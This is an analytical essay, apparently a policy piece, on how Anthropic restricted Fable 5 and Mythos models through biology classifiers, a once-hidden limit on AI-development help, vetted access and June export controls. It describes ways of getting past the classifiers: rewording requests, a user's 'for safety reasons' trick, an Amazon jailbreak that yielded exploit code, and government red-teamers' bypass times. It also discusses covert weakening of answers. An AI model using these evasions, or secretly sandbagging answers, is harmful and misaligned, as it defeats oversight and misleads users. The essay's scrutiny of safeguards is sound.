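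Anthropic had kept the limit secret because a user who sees every block can keep rewording a request until it gets through. A visible classifier therefore has to block a wider range of requests to be equally hard to evade, and it stops more harmless ones. Mowshowitz quotes a user who claimed that Fable 5 would help with his research as long as he wrote "for safety reasons" every six words and never used the word "improve". Mowshowitz presumes that the user was mostly joking, but Anthropic wanted to prevent this kind of trial and error.

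### Objections to secrecy and objections to any limit

The critics raised different objections. Most of the statements in the table come from Goldman's report, and Elie Bakouch's comes from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback*.

| Critic | Objection | Does making the limit visible answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Elie Bakouch, of the startup Prime Intellect | Secretly changing the prompt or the model amounts to lying to the user | Yes |
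| Dean Ball, former White House adviser on technology | "Secret sabotage" makes AI safety look like an excuse for monopoly | Mostly |
| Nathan Lambert, researcher on open models | He was losing access to the best models for his work, and losing it covertly | Only the second part |
| Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI | Anthropic uses its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else | No |
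| Behnam Neyshabur, former Anthropic researcher | Concentrating these capabilities in one company slows science | No |

The objection to secrecy is especially strong when the users are researchers. Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 to program two training methods she wants to compare, and the classifier fires on only one. The method with the weakened code does worse, and she publishes a false result. A hidden limit would also distort measurements of uplift, because a trial of how much Fable 5 helps people build AI models would partly measure the weakened version without the experimenters knowing.

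A secret limit also makes users doubt answers it didn't affect. Mowshowitz argues that it does more harm for people to suspect sabotage in 3% of their requests than for a visible limit to stop 0.3% of them, which is ten times the share Anthropic had planned to affect. He adds, correctly, that every AI company holds its models back in ways users can't see, for instance on sexual content. But users can usually tell when a model is avoiding a subject, whereas Fable 5 would have appeared to be doing its best.

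Ball later took a milder view, according to Mowshowitz. He still thought Anthropic should have known better, but he credited it with correcting the mistake quickly. He considered its other restrictions crude but basically necessary.

Howard's objection is harder to answer. Anthropic can say that it knows its own safeguards and can't vouch for other companies'. But if the worry is the overall pace of AI development, the limit exempts Anthropic, the developer with the best-documented acceleration.

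Neyshabur gave the example of people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. As written, the limit does not cover them, because it targets the largest language models rather than specialised medical models. But a cancer researcher may need training code that looks much like a language-model developer's. The visible classifier is wider than the narrow, hidden one it replaced, so it is more likely to stop her. The change that satisfied Bakouch may therefore have made Neyshabur's problem worse.

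It is unclear whether the limit still applies to newer models. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the September model, describes changes to the safeguards for biology, cybersecurity and *distillation*, the training of one model on another's answers. It doesn't mention AI development, and neither does the product page for Mythos 5.2, released in November. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, says the two November models differ only in their safeguards, "primarily in biology and cybersecurity". Anthropic runs access programmes for vetted people in those two fields, but these announcements mention no equivalent for researchers, even safety researchers, who need help with pretraining.

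### Biology, from broad blocks to narrower ones

The limit on biology was visible from the start and much broader. Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Users who asked about symptoms or laboratory results got an answer from the older model instead. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

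Anthropic's recent models already had classifiers against plainly harmful requests in chemistry and biology. Anthropic added new ones because questions from expert teams working on novel weapons can look like ordinary research. For example, scientists who develop a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxins in snake venom.

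In an invented example of what is at stake in setting a classifier, 100 out of a million biology requests come from people planning harm.

| | Dangerous requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow classifier | 80 of 100 | 1%, or about 10,000 |
| Broad classifier | 99 of 100 | 90%, or about 900,000 |

The broad classifier stops 19 more dangerous requests than the narrow one, and about 890,000 more harmless ones. Even the narrow one stops 125 harmless requests for every dangerous one, because dangerous requests are rare. Whether the broad classifier is worthwhile depends on how much harm one missed request could do and how much a user with a harmless request loses by getting the older model's answer. Anthropic judged that the harm could be catastrophic, and that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

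In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules from which the classifier learns what to block, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier. It reported that these changes cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products in testing. *Made with Fable 5.1* later described the same improvement more narrowly, as 85% fewer blocks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Under the narrower description, researchers may not have benefited. If there were 1,000 fallbacks a day, 800 on elementary questions and 200 on research, an 85% cut in all of them would leave 150. The same cut in only the elementary ones would leave 320, including all 200 on research.

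The restrictions that remained fit the second description better. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cut biology blocks by about another 40% in early testing. If the two figures are comparable, for every 100 blocks at launch there were 15 in August and 9 in November. But Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research, so patients, students and doctors have gained most.

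### Access for vetted researchers

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers a version of Claude with looser biology safeguards. Anthropic was planning a program like this in June. By the start of September, it had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, and had opened Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2. So for at least twelve weeks after Fable 5 came out, most biologists could not use it for research.

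Approval also has conditions. By default, Anthropic keeps data from anyone using a Mythos model, for 30 days, to check for misuse. This retention may worry a company with unpublished drug candidates. Anthropic is introducing a system in which customers store the data themselves.

OpenAI has a similar scheme. Its *Life science research special access program* says that standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. OpenAI offers selected institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas after reviewing their biosafety, security and intended use. Institutions also need a service agreement with OpenAI, which excludes scientists whose employers aren't customers.

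Vetting makes sense because it uses information that a classifier lacks, such as who is asking and whether she works in a properly run laboratory. The drawback is that a private company, sometimes together with a government, decides which scientists get the best tools. Anthropic also has its own interests in biology. The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) reports that the company has built a laboratory near San Francisco and bought the biotechnology firm Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. Anthropic says it wants to work on diseases that drug companies neglect, and a spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. But Howard's complaint about AI research could now apply to biology too, if Anthropic's scientists compete with people who are waiting for the company's approval.

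### The export controls of June

On June 12, two days after Anthropic promised to make its limits visible, the US government imposed its own restrictions on both models. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, both in the United States and abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

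The government imposed the controls because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic mentions neither biology nor the speed of AI research as a reason. The controls did stop researchers from using the models, but there is no sign that the government imposed them because of research uplift.

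Anthropic tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no advantage over tools already available. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but others can repeat the test with the same models.

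The government could reasonably have worried about what else would get through, since a bypass found within three days of release is a reason to doubt the safeguards, even if the first thing it exposes is harmless. Anthropic replies that most jailbreaks are narrow, and that nobody had found a *universal* one, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. It trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more ordinary programming. The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, found both extraordinarily strong. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

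Afterwards Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

The first of these is harmful capability uplift, measured against existing tools. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon jailbreak would have scored very low on this measure if the government had applied it in June.

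### What a limit has to achieve

A limit on a research tool always burdens honest users. To justify that burden, the limit should restrict the people who pose the risk, spare most others, and be hard to avoid by switching to another model. Outsiders should also be able to check that it meets these conditions.

Users whose requests Anthropic blocks can still use Opus, so the limit removes only the advantage Fable has over Opus. The limit can't provide more protection than that, and an honest user loses no more than that if Opus will do the task.

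### Reaching the risky users

In biology, the broad classifier helps guard against people who disguise their intentions, because it sends virology questions to the weaker model regardless of who asks or what reason they give.

The limit does nothing against someone who steals the model. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work. It did not believe that states were making this a priority. The limit is therefore most useful against capable groups that lack a state's resources. There is little public evidence about how many such groups exist. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic said in September it had found examples where its systems could have been used towards developing biological weapons, and that the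 claim met some scepticism.

The limit on AI development is much less well targeted. To build a dangerous frontier model, a developer needs enormous computing power, and most companies that have it also have advanced models of their own to help. OpenAI's researchers don't depend on Fable 5. Academics and small firms do, but few of them could train a frontier model however much help they got. That leaves well-funded developers whose own models are clearly worse than Anthropic's. If Anthropic mainly had foreign companies of this kind in mind, the limit has a coherent but small target, and such companies can disguise who they are. Anthropic says that distillation often involves thousands of fake accounts.

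### Sparing everyone else

Most users hardly notice the limits. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that at launch the new classifiers together fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. On a general test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards, scored 75.3%.

Limits on biology mostly affect biologists, who are a small share of users. Protein design gives some idea of what they are missing. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 targets, and outside laboratories found that nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. On three targets, its best designs bound about ten times as tightly as the best competition entries, though on one of those three, an entry that attached to a different part of the target did about as well. Mythos 5.1 also rewrote seven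 widely used biology programs to run 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic says this work would normally take a team of engineers weeks.

These results show what the model can do, but they overstate what biologists lose under the limit, because the right comparison is with the best model they can still use. In a later protein design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 82.6%. If that small gap were typical, biologists would lose little by using Opus for work that its safeguards allow. But the limit would also prevent little harm, since a malicious user would be nearly as well off with Opus. To justify the limit, Anthropic would need to show that the gap is much larger on dangerous tasks than on useful ones, and the published scores don't show this. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* adds that many delays in drug development come from policy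 and operations, which no model removes.

Nobody has published a count of research projects that the limits delayed or prevented. Anthropic reports how often its classifiers are triggered, but these figures can mislead if they come from everyday use, because biologists who give up on Fable stop triggering the classifier. Blocks would then fall even if the classifier were no more accurate. A survey of biologists who use Claude or have stopped using it would better show how much the limits hinder research.

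Even less information is available about the limits on AI development. The 0.03% estimate was for the hidden limit. Anthropic warned that the visible limit would stop more harmless requests, but did not say how many.

### Switching to another model

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that gap holds, an open model about as capable as Fable 5 would appear around October. Its developer may build in safeguards, but people who run the model on their own computers can remove them.

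The four-month estimate is for AI in general, and the lag could be longer in biology. Even so, it suggests that a limit on any one model gives only temporary protection. If each new model comes with the same limit, restricted users stay about four months behind. In biology, that delay could still be valuable if defenders use it to prepare, for example by screening DNA orders more strictly.

A four-month lag makes a fairly modest difference in AI development. Suppose researchers with the newest model have an uplift of 2, and uplift doubles every year. A rival using models four months older has an uplift of about 1.6. By Greenblatt's formulas, the first company's overall progress is about 1.31 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the rival's is 1.19 times as fast, so the limit would slow the rival by about 9%. If uplift grew faster, the lag would slow the rival more.

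A rival developer whose request Anthropic blocks may not have to wait for an open model. Unless OpenAI also limits help with AI development, the developer can use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 42.8% on a difficult programming test in Anthropic's own comparison, against 49.1% for Fable 5.2. A biologist with bad intentions has fewer alternatives, since OpenAI also restricts dual-use biology. The availability of alternatives is the best argument for developers to adopt limits together, and it makes Anthropic's limit on AI development look weak as long as Anthropic acts alone.

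People can also try to defeat the classifiers. Anthropic's launch testing included more than 1,000 hours in which nobody found a universal jailbreak. Mowshowitz reports that the UK government's testers took a few hours to get an answer to a single harmful request about cyberattacks, and two days to get the model to complete longer tasks. That is too much trouble for most people but not for a skilled team. If the same were true in biology, the limit would delay the most dangerous users by days but stop honest researchers completely, because they don't try to get around it.

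### Checking that a limit works

Users could not have checked the hidden limit on AI development and would have had to trust Anthropic's figure of 0.03%. Mowshowitz notes that many people confidently claimed the true rate was much higher. Now that blocks are visible, users can count them, complain about mistakes and compare experiences. They still can't see when the classifier lets a dangerous request through.

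Outsiders also need to be able to check the reason for a limit. In cybersecurity, a government body tested the safeguards, and Anthropic named the models that could match what the jailbreak had exposed. In biology, MCNAIR points out that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks from Mythos 5.1, although it had let outsiders examine the model for several other risks. The case for restricting thousands of biologists therefore rests largely on Anthropic's judgement of its own exercises. In AI development, Anthropic has not published an estimate of how much Fable 5 would speed up another developer or how much the limit slows one down.

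A company could make both kinds of limit easier to check without revealing how to evade them. It could give independent experts a random sample of blocked and allowed requests, with names removed, and publish how many of each the experts thought the classifier got wrong. Because dangerous requests are rare, the experts would also need to submit realistic ones themselves and record how many got through. For access programmes, the company could report how many researchers applied, how many it accepted and how long they waited. An outside body could also give the same research tasks to Fable, the fallback and the best open model, and recommend lifting a limit once the other two performed as well as Fable.
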